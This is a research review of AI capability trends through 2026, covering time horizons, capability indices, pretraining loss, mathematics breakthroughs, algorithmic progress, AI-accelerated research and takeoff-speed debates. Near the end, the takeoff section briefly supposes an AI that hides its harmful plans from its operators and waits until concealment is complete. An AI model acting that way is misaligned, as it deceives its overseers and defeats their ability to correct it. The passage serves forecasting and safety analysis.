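METR measures capability on a scale that is easier to picture. To calculate models' time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. The later version has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. For each model, METR fits

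p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a β of roughly 0.6. With those values, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person 1.2 hours, half of those that take 12 hours, and 40% of those that take 24. Nobody could safely hand it a 12-hour job and walk away.

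Opus 4.6 looked like a jump when it came out. Its time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, compared with about five for its predecessor, released ten weeks earlier. Cotra had predicted in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

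METR (2026) later found that the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. If horizons double every four months, a five-hour record should grow to about seven and a half hours in ten weeks, so there was no jump on the private tasks alone. Most of the drop came from removing a few optimisation tasks at which the model was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

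METR also changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could be steeper, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Differences of this size between two neighbouring models are therefore very weak evidence of a jump.

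The long-run trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The tasks in the new suite are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

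Records from real work suggest that capabilities rose more slowly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. OpenAI's loss was falling quickly in those months, so if a general jump in research ability had followed, it should have been visible in the internal horizon.

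### The missing break of 2026

According to Techkoll, three METR researchers wrote in a note on 5 December that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. They had some reason to expect one, since a model's loss is probably related to at least some aspects of its intelligence.

Epoch AI's scores show how closely the frontier kept to its line.

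| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | Trend at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

If the pace had tripled in February, the frontier would have been almost 10 points above the line by June, well outside Epoch AI's prediction interval. A pace 50% faster would have added only about 2.4 points, which could easily go unnoticed in these data, particularly because the line was fitted to the same models. The scores therefore rule out anything like a sevenfold acceleration, but not a modest one.

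They also end too early to be decisive. Epoch AI took its data on 1 September, before OpenAI released GPT-6. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, and most of the fall in OpenAI's loss came with later models. METR's researchers wrote three months later, after GPT-6.2 came out, so their statement is somewhat stronger evidence on this point.

OpenAI's main models did improve slightly faster after GPT-5.2. They gained 10.6 points in the year from o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5.2, while loss barely moved, and then 7.8 points in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026), or about 13 a year. Renewed progress in pretraining might explain the difference, but so might measurement error.

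METR's proposed explanation is that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use additional tokens to think. Loss measures only the first. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI's own post also says written reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. The ECI and METR's index let models write as much as helps them, so scores depend on both abilities, and a break in the trend of one might not show in the total.

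| Source of yearly gain in index points | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better prediction of each token | 2 | 9 |
| Better use of additional tokens | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

The weakness of this explanation is that it requires a coincidence, in which progress in using additional tokens slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up, and by about the right amount. This could have happened, because a company has limited researchers and chips, and reinforcement learning may have used up its easiest gains by 2026. But the note presents the idea only as a hypothesis.

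A simpler possibility is that lower loss now adds little to these scores, because a reasoning model can catch many of its own mistakes and so gains less from being right the first time. Testing the same models with written reasoning switched off would help decide between this and METR's explanation. If METR's is right, the scores without written reasoning should show a clear break in 2026, and the benefit of allowing more tokens should have grown more slowly than before.

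### Open problems in mathematics

The strongest evidence for a jump comes from outside the indices. Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and many more followed within months. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

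Mathematicians had been resolving fewer than one of these problems a year, so on the years-of-progress measure, resolving 32 in six months put progress more than 33 years ahead of the old rate. AI Impacts would call a gain of that size in one step a moderate discontinuity. The losses and the capability indices improved by far less on this measure.

Yet steady improvement could produce this pattern. An open problem is one that people have tried and failed to solve, so the list contains no easy ones. Suppose 100 open problems have difficulties spread evenly from 100 to 140, and an AI system's ability starts at 60 and rises by 10 points a year. The system solves none of them in the first four years and 25 in the fifth, because its steadily rising ability has then passed the level that human mathematicians had reached.

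OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows more clearly how far past that level its model was. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 722 papers on 372 open problems. The model fully solved 63% of the problems and proved special cases of another 27%. One result was the first proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a whole strip of the region where they might lie.

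OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly 9% of the total. If the model had become far more capable than human mathematicians, it should probably have made progress on more of them. A rate of 9% fits better with a model that has recently reached the level of difficulty where open problems begin. This isn't proof, since the hardest problems may be far beyond any likely jump. The rate also clearly depends a great deal on the choice of problems, as an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45% on another set.

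The scale of the effort also made the change look more abrupt. Leech and colleagues report that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price a company can try thousands of problems at once, which no group of mathematicians could do, and then publish the successes on a single day. The count of solved problems can jump when a developer runs such a search, even if the model has been able to solve them for some time.

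The wave of AI results does not mainly reflect a narrow skill at searching for counterexamples. Only 21% of the problems in OpenAI's release were solved by counterexample, and djbinder found about the same share among AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers, allows a closer check because models have been tested on it repeatedly. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. This rise of more than 90 points in 14 months crosses the steep middle of an S-shaped curve, which makes it look sudden.

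Under the ECI's formula, a rise from 5% to 97.6% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 770. The general frontier gains around 16 ECI points in 14 months, so steady progress would account for the whole rise if each point multiplied the odds on this test by 1.5. A benchmark that steep is possible, though it would be four times as steep as the one in the earlier example. A model on this path would have passed 50% in about January 2026, so scores from that winter would help show whether mathematics had advanced faster than other capabilities.

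### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

An unexpected ability would do the most damage in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of what it called a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

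Seven months is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires, but a defender who had planned on the old trend would still have had seven months less than expected to repair software. The two skills may have differed because an exploit usually has to work from beginning to end, like an answer on a strictly scored arithmetic test, while a search for flaws yields more partial results.

The general measures showed no corresponding break that would have warned anyone. Anthropic's loss was still near its old trend, and Fable 5, which the company released in June as a model of the same class, was only half an ECI point above the frontier line.

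### How far pretraining was responsible

The mathematics results came soon after OpenAI's loss fell, so a connection is plausible. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an unreleased model from the same pretraining run, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But these models also had more computing power for each answer and newer reinforcement learning, which works especially well in mathematics.

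Reinforcement learning may also turn a moderate improvement in the base model into a large improvement in the finished model, once the base model passes a threshold. Suppose a base model finds the key step in a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and developers let it make 100 attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning. It will succeed at least once on about 1% of such problems, so developers will have almost no successes to reward. If better pretraining raises the rate to one in 100, the model will succeed at least once on 63% of them, and reinforcement learning can make those successes routine.

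This is only an illustration, but it shows why the credit is hard to divide. On this account, the years when loss stayed flat and the years when it fell fast were both necessary, because OpenAI developed its reinforcement learning on the older base models and then applied it to much better ones. Raschka adds a third factor, the software "harness" around a model, which lets the model apply its knowledge. A harness that keeps notes, runs programs and starts many attempts can make an old ability useful for the first time.

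The cleanest test would be to give the base model behind o3 the same later training and computing power as GPT-6.2 Astra, then try it on the same open problems. If it solved nearly as many, pretraining would explain little of Astra's advantage. The nearest public evidence is Ivanov's fit to open models, where about half of the gain in ECI came without any fall in loss. If closed models are similar, lower loss explains at most about half of their general progress. That average is weak evidence about mathematics in particular, because an ability near a threshold could depend much more on the last small drop in loss.

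Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as loss enters the range from 0.68 to 0.70. The mathematics results give this some support, because something important did happen when loss reached a new low. But they are one example, and people identified 0.76 as the important level only after the results came in. Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss also applies to this forecast, since Pachocki gives a range of loss but doesn't name an ability that should appear there.

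That omission makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. The ECI frontier is gaining about 7 points every six months, and if that trend continues, models will be noticeably more capable by the time they reach 0.70 even without a jump there. A more precise forecast would name particular tasks and give the success rates expected at 0.73, 0.71 and 0.69. OpenAI could check it by taking snapshots during a training run, applying the same reinforcement learning to each one, and testing the results.

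## Better algorithms and data, and AI that helps find them

A developer can lower loss without using more compute by finding a better way to train. Such discoveries usually add a little to the pace of scaling each year. They could cause a more abrupt improvement if one discovery were very large, or if AI began making them much faster than people do.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain level of performance in 2024 and needs only a quarter of that in 2026. Its algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold, or twofold a year. Such gains are hard to measure in practice because developers usually change their methods and their compute at the same time.

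Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the two using the statistical method behind the ECI. They assumed that a model's capability is

C = k · ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation share their methods and data and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer using old methods would have had to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to make the same gain.

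The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of k. It is a factor of 4 per year using only the Llama 2 models and 20 using only the Llama 3.1 models, and the full range is 1 to 50. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress.

On the central estimate, better methods account for a little over half of the yearly gain in capability. Kaplan makes a stronger claim, that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Kaplan can see Anthropic's training runs, and most of the company's 2026 models used modest compute, which is consistent with the claim.

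Both statements cover post-training as well as pretraining. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If half the rise in b came from post-training, roughly the share that Ivanov found for open models, then pretraining methods improved by a factor of about 2.4 a year. An older estimate for pretraining alone, which Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain, is a factor of 2.8 a year, or 22,000 in total between 2012 and 2023.

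### Data against model design

A better training method can mean better text or a better network. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to find out which had contributed more. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and an openly published model recipe, which specifies things like the network's design and learning-rate schedule. They trained small models on combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because loss is not a fair comparison between models trained on different text.

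At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and switching recipes helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The 2019 dataset contained only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer datasets start from crawls of the whole web, and some use a classifier trained to predict which documents will improve a model.

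The two kinds of improvement were nearly independent, so multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain over six years, or a factor of about 1.9 per year.

GPT-6 Astra used about 90 million times as much compute as these tiny runs, and Patel and Han give reasons why the balance might differ at that scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from seeing only good text, while a large one can learn from mediocre text too. A developer that filtered strictly for a large model would also have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. Gundlach and colleagues note that in a larger study, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

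Small experiments probably also understate the value of better model design. Much of that design work keeps long training runs on many chips from breaking down, and its benefit doesn't show up in runs too small to break down. It could greatly help a company whose large runs keep failing, as OpenAI's reportedly did before 2026.

Patel and Han's result suggests one way pretraining could stall. The web isn't growing fast enough to keep supplying better datasets, and filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much. If synthetic text doesn't make up the difference, the main source of past gains will dwindle. Patel and Han say they have no active reason to expect this, and they did not test synthetic text.

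The same result could also support a forecast of faster progress. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that automated researchers could find many data improvements by trial and error. An AI agent could train small models on differently filtered text and keep whichever filter worked best.

### Methods that work better at scale

Some methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixtures of experts. In the example, using this design is equivalent to having 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times the compute in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The benefit at other run sizes can be calculated by assuming that it grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute.

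| Compute of the run (FLOP) | What the design is worth, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.85 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 |
| 10²² | 1.8 |
| 10²⁵ | 4.0 |
| 10²⁷ | 6.7 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the design hurts performance, so a researcher who tested it there would probably drop it. A developer that tried it anyway in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would at once gain the equivalent of four times the compute. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about threefold a year since GPT-4, so this gain would equal about 15 months of growth. AI Impacts would call a jump a discontinuity only if it equaled at least ten years of progress, which at that rate would take a method equivalent to 59,000 times the compute.

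No known change in method comes close to that. The biggest change in Gundlach and colleagues' study was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. They trained both kinds at sizes from 1.6 million to about 29 million parameters and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to get within 3.4 of the assumed loss floor, and 29 times less to get within 2.5. The advantage grew because the transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased.

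By their estimate, the switch was equivalent to using about 77 times the compute at the scale of training runs in 2017, when transformers appeared. That is about three years of growth, since compute for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year. A jump of that size would seriously surprise a forecaster, but it is less than a third of AI Impacts' threshold. At the scale of 2023 runs, the advantage had reached about 350 times, but developers gained the increase gradually as their runs grew.

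Gundlach and colleagues tested other changes, including newer activation functions, normalisation and optimizers, and found that most gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gives a total of 21.7 times, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9 times. A developer that adopts a dozen promising ideas together should therefore expect a smaller gain than it would calculate from testing each one separately.

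Changes made to transformers since 2017 lowered the loss curve without making it noticeably steeper. This is roughly what Liu and Gore's theory predicts, but the comparison with LSTMs suggests a different kind of network could have a different slope.

Extrapolating to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's new balance between model size and data, both of which matter more at larger scales. The figures depend heavily on the measured slopes, and the researchers acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have performed better. If the figures are broadly right, much of what looks like steady progress in methods came from using a few old discoveries in ever larger runs.

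The measured pace also depends on which old model is the baseline. In one calculation, mixtures of experts trained with growing compute become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the yearly improvement over transformers is zero. A high growth rate measured from an old baseline therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement over current models.

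A slowdown in compute growth would therefore slow AI progress more than the scaling laws alone imply. If training runs stop growing, the benefits of known methods stop growing too, and researchers can't discover methods that work only in larger runs.

A temporary limit on how low companies can push pretraining loss could lead to a rapid fall in loss once it ended. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would still have an incentive to look for better methods under the limit. Their discoveries would accumulate unused, and a company could quickly return to near its earlier trend if it broke the limit or the limit was relaxed. OpenAI may already have experienced something similar by accident, if its fast fall in loss in 2026 came from a two-year backlog.

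### The feedback argument

Progress could accelerate much more because AI models can now do some of the work of AI researchers. Better models could find better pretraining methods, which would produce still better models, and each cycle could be faster than the last.

This depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Davidson describes a common way to model this with a single number, r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and its rate of research grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Suppose also that the total amount of research ever done takes 12 months to double for the first time.

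| r | Months for each later doubling of total research | Gain in efficiency per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17, 24, 34 | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 2.8 times |

Above 1, progress keeps accelerating until some other limit stops it. Below 1, the feedback still helps, but it weakens over time.

Methods that help more at larger scale can make r look higher than it is. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company's efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But part of that gain comes from the larger run. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods would do only as well as the old ones at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain.

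Davidson thinks this kind of bias is small, because companies probably compare methods every few months, before compute has grown much. But if research effort tripled in that year, correcting for it would lower r from 1.10 to 0.83, and the forecast would change from accelerating to slowing progress.

### Forecasts of an avalanche

Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) describes the forecast as being about deep learning research in general. Lorica notes that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to the discoveries.

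Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, while the only sure way to check a pretraining method is to train a model with it. Small tests also need little computation, but they can mislead when a method's benefit changes with scale. Filtering text may be closer to mathematics because an agent can try thousands of filters on small models, though the best filter for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

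Even a real avalanche of discoveries might lower the loss only slightly. Suppose the loss on OpenAI's test code can't fall below 0.6, and that a tenfold gain in effective compute removes about a third of the loss above that floor, as Liu and Gore's exponent implies. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761, a year of discoveries equivalent to ten times the compute would bring it to 0.71. A year of discoveries equivalent to a hundred times the compute, or about four years of recent growth in the largest runs, would bring it to 0.675. That fall of 0.086 is smaller than the one on Cotra and Denain's fitted line between February and November 2026.

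### How much AI already speeds up research

Huxiu reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining. OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so these rates may be higher than they would be for research as a whole. An agent that monitors a training run saves researchers time, but it doesn't shorten the run or improve its method.

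The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team measured progress on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

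METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the old pace is 1, that means AI added about 0.7 and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 without it.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

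The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3. Short series of scores can also seem to accelerate by chance. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress and searched it for accelerations, their method wrongly found one 38% of the time on average. METR's analysis was different and drew on much more than scores, but it also had to rely on a short record.

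Readers can't check the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. dprkay points out that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

### Reinforcement learning arriving late

METR may instead have measured the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic, which is how nostalgebraist explains the company's trend break. If reinforcement learning had doubled the industry's pace in 2024, and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before. But each company sped up only once, by a factor of about two. Coding agents were not yet good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's acceleration, so nostalgebraist sees little reason to credit them with a similar one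 at Anthropic.

Anthropic's loss record helps separate the two explanations because reinforcement learning barely affects loss. Loss was still near its old trend in April 2026, about six months after capability scores began rising faster. This fits nostalgebraist's account of the early part of the acceleration.

But reinforcement learning can't easily explain why loss then began to fall faster. If METR is right that training compute did not grow faster, the most likely cause is better pretraining methods. The delay is also plausible, since dprkay guesses that progress in pretraining methods takes three to six months to show up in results. However, the record after April is short, and it doesn't show whether people or AI found the methods.

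*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's data count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a similar effect. OpenAI researchers' use of AI tokens had risen about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in late November, The News International reported that the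 laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

These statements can both be true. AI could be doing a large share of the work while ideas become harder to find, which would leave the overall pace unchanged. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing progress too recent to appear in the October figures.

### The limit on experiments

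Researchers need chips as well as ideas, and AI doesn't automatically provide more chips. Suppose a pretraining project takes ten days, with four spent writing code and analysing results and six spent waiting for experiments. If AI does the coding and analysis instantly, the project still takes six days, so research is only 1.7 times as fast. Any further gain has to come from more chips or more informative experiments. OpenAI's number of experiments per researcher would stay flat, as it did, if chips were the limit, but the flat number could also mean that researchers were running larger or better-chosen experiments.

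Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses Anthropic's experience to assess this limit. On the most extreme view, extra research labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. The pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against that view if AI was the main cause. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute would cap the acceleration at several times today's pace, and the doubling is consistent with this more moderate view. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

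Compute probably limits pretraining research more than most other AI research. Although Kaplan credits algorithms with most recent progress, he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In Davidson's mixture-of-experts example, the benefit reaches threefold only at about 10²⁴ FLOP, and a test of that size would occupy 25,000 H100s for about a day. If AI agents proposed ten times as many methods, the developer would have ten times as many to test, and the methods most likely to produce a sudden jump at a new scale would need the most compute to test.

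## Historical comparisons and expert forecasts

The public records of AI loss and capability cover only a few years, which is too short to establish how often technologies improve in sudden jumps. Records for some older technologies go back centuries, and some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to score.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises AI Impacts' measurements of progress in 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The sample is far from random because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward, and searching online images for abrupt graphs, then picked cases that looked promising and had usable data.

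Sixty-three events produced 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress. Only ten of those events produced jumps of more than a century's progress that the researchers judged robust.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of progress in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
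| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
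| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Some of these jumps happened because a technology improved steadily but couldn't affect the record until it passed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. Planes then improved for years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. When a plane could first cross the ocean nonstop, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace points out that an observer could have predicted the missile's jump. An unpowered projectile must travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first missile with enough range was bound to beat every plane by a wide margin.

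Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor relied on newly discovered physics. Physicists had thought that accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but the new material superconducted at over 90. The Great Eastern and the Paris Gun were less impressive jumps, because they happened when someone chose to pay for an extreme ship or gun that few others wanted. Grace suspects that the gun had been feasible for some time.

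Progress often sped up after a jump. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin per year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin per year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

### What the base rate says about pretraining

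The historical trends AI Impacts studied each had a large, robust jump about once in 1,000 years on average, which implies a 1% chance in any decade. But such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. If OpenAI published the losses of another dozen models, and each had a 1.4% chance of such a jump, there would be about a 16% chance that at least one made a century's progress in one step. The two estimates differ because some historical trends have decades between records, while AI companies release new models every few months. Both are probably too high for an ordinary trend, since AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to jump. It describes its figures as a loose upper bound.

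The study is even less useful for smaller jumps. It counted only jumps of at least ten years, so it doesn't estimate how often a technology gets three or five years ahead of its trend. It would not have counted OpenAI's lead over its old loss trend, which was about 4.6 years by METR's fit. Neither of the study's two AI trends had a jump large enough to count. Progress in chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

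The type of measure seems to matter a lot. The 16 trends that tracked a feature other than a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. The six trends that tracked roughly what a product was for had only two jumps, neither large. Pretraining loss resembles the second group, because developers train base models specifically to lower it. An ability such as finding security holes is more like the first, at least until developers start training for it. This mildly supports expecting smoother progress in loss than in particular abilities, though six trends are very few.

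### Whether a slightly worse system comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. If a company could spend $2 billion on a system powerful enough to take over the world, a competitor could probably have spent $1 billion six months earlier on one that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. If many people are looking for such opportunities, each great advance should follow a slightly smaller one that was already changing the world.

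Under the test Christiano proposed for this view, world output should double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% when Christiano wrote. AI Impacts applied a similar test to history and found that world output had almost always doubled over some period before doubling in a quarter of that time. The exceptions were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

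"Slow" takeoff in this sense could still feel very fast. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length, and Christiano described AI doubling the speed of AI research, perhaps doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into one year. Christiano also gave a more abrupt, "fast" takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

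Yudkowsky accepts that every great advance has precursors but denies that the precursors have nearly as much effect. His examples include a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, the reaction shrinks to about 0.005% of its original size after 10,000 generations, but if each leads to 1.001 more, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky expects a similar threshold in AI that improves itself. A system just below the threshold might have much the same design as its successor but accomplish very little.

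Other thresholds could lie outside the AI. For example, a system that could hide only 95% of its harmful plans from its operators would have reason not to act until it could hide all of them. Yudkowsky also doubts that weaker AI would double world output in time to give a warning. He argues that regulation and slow adoption would limit its economic effects, and that a much stronger system might arrive before companies had put the weaker one to use.

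### Chimpanzees, humans and what evolution selected for

Yudkowsky's main example is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain structures as humans, but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. If evolution could produce such a gap with relatively few genetic changes, a modest change to an AI's design might produce a similar jump in capability.

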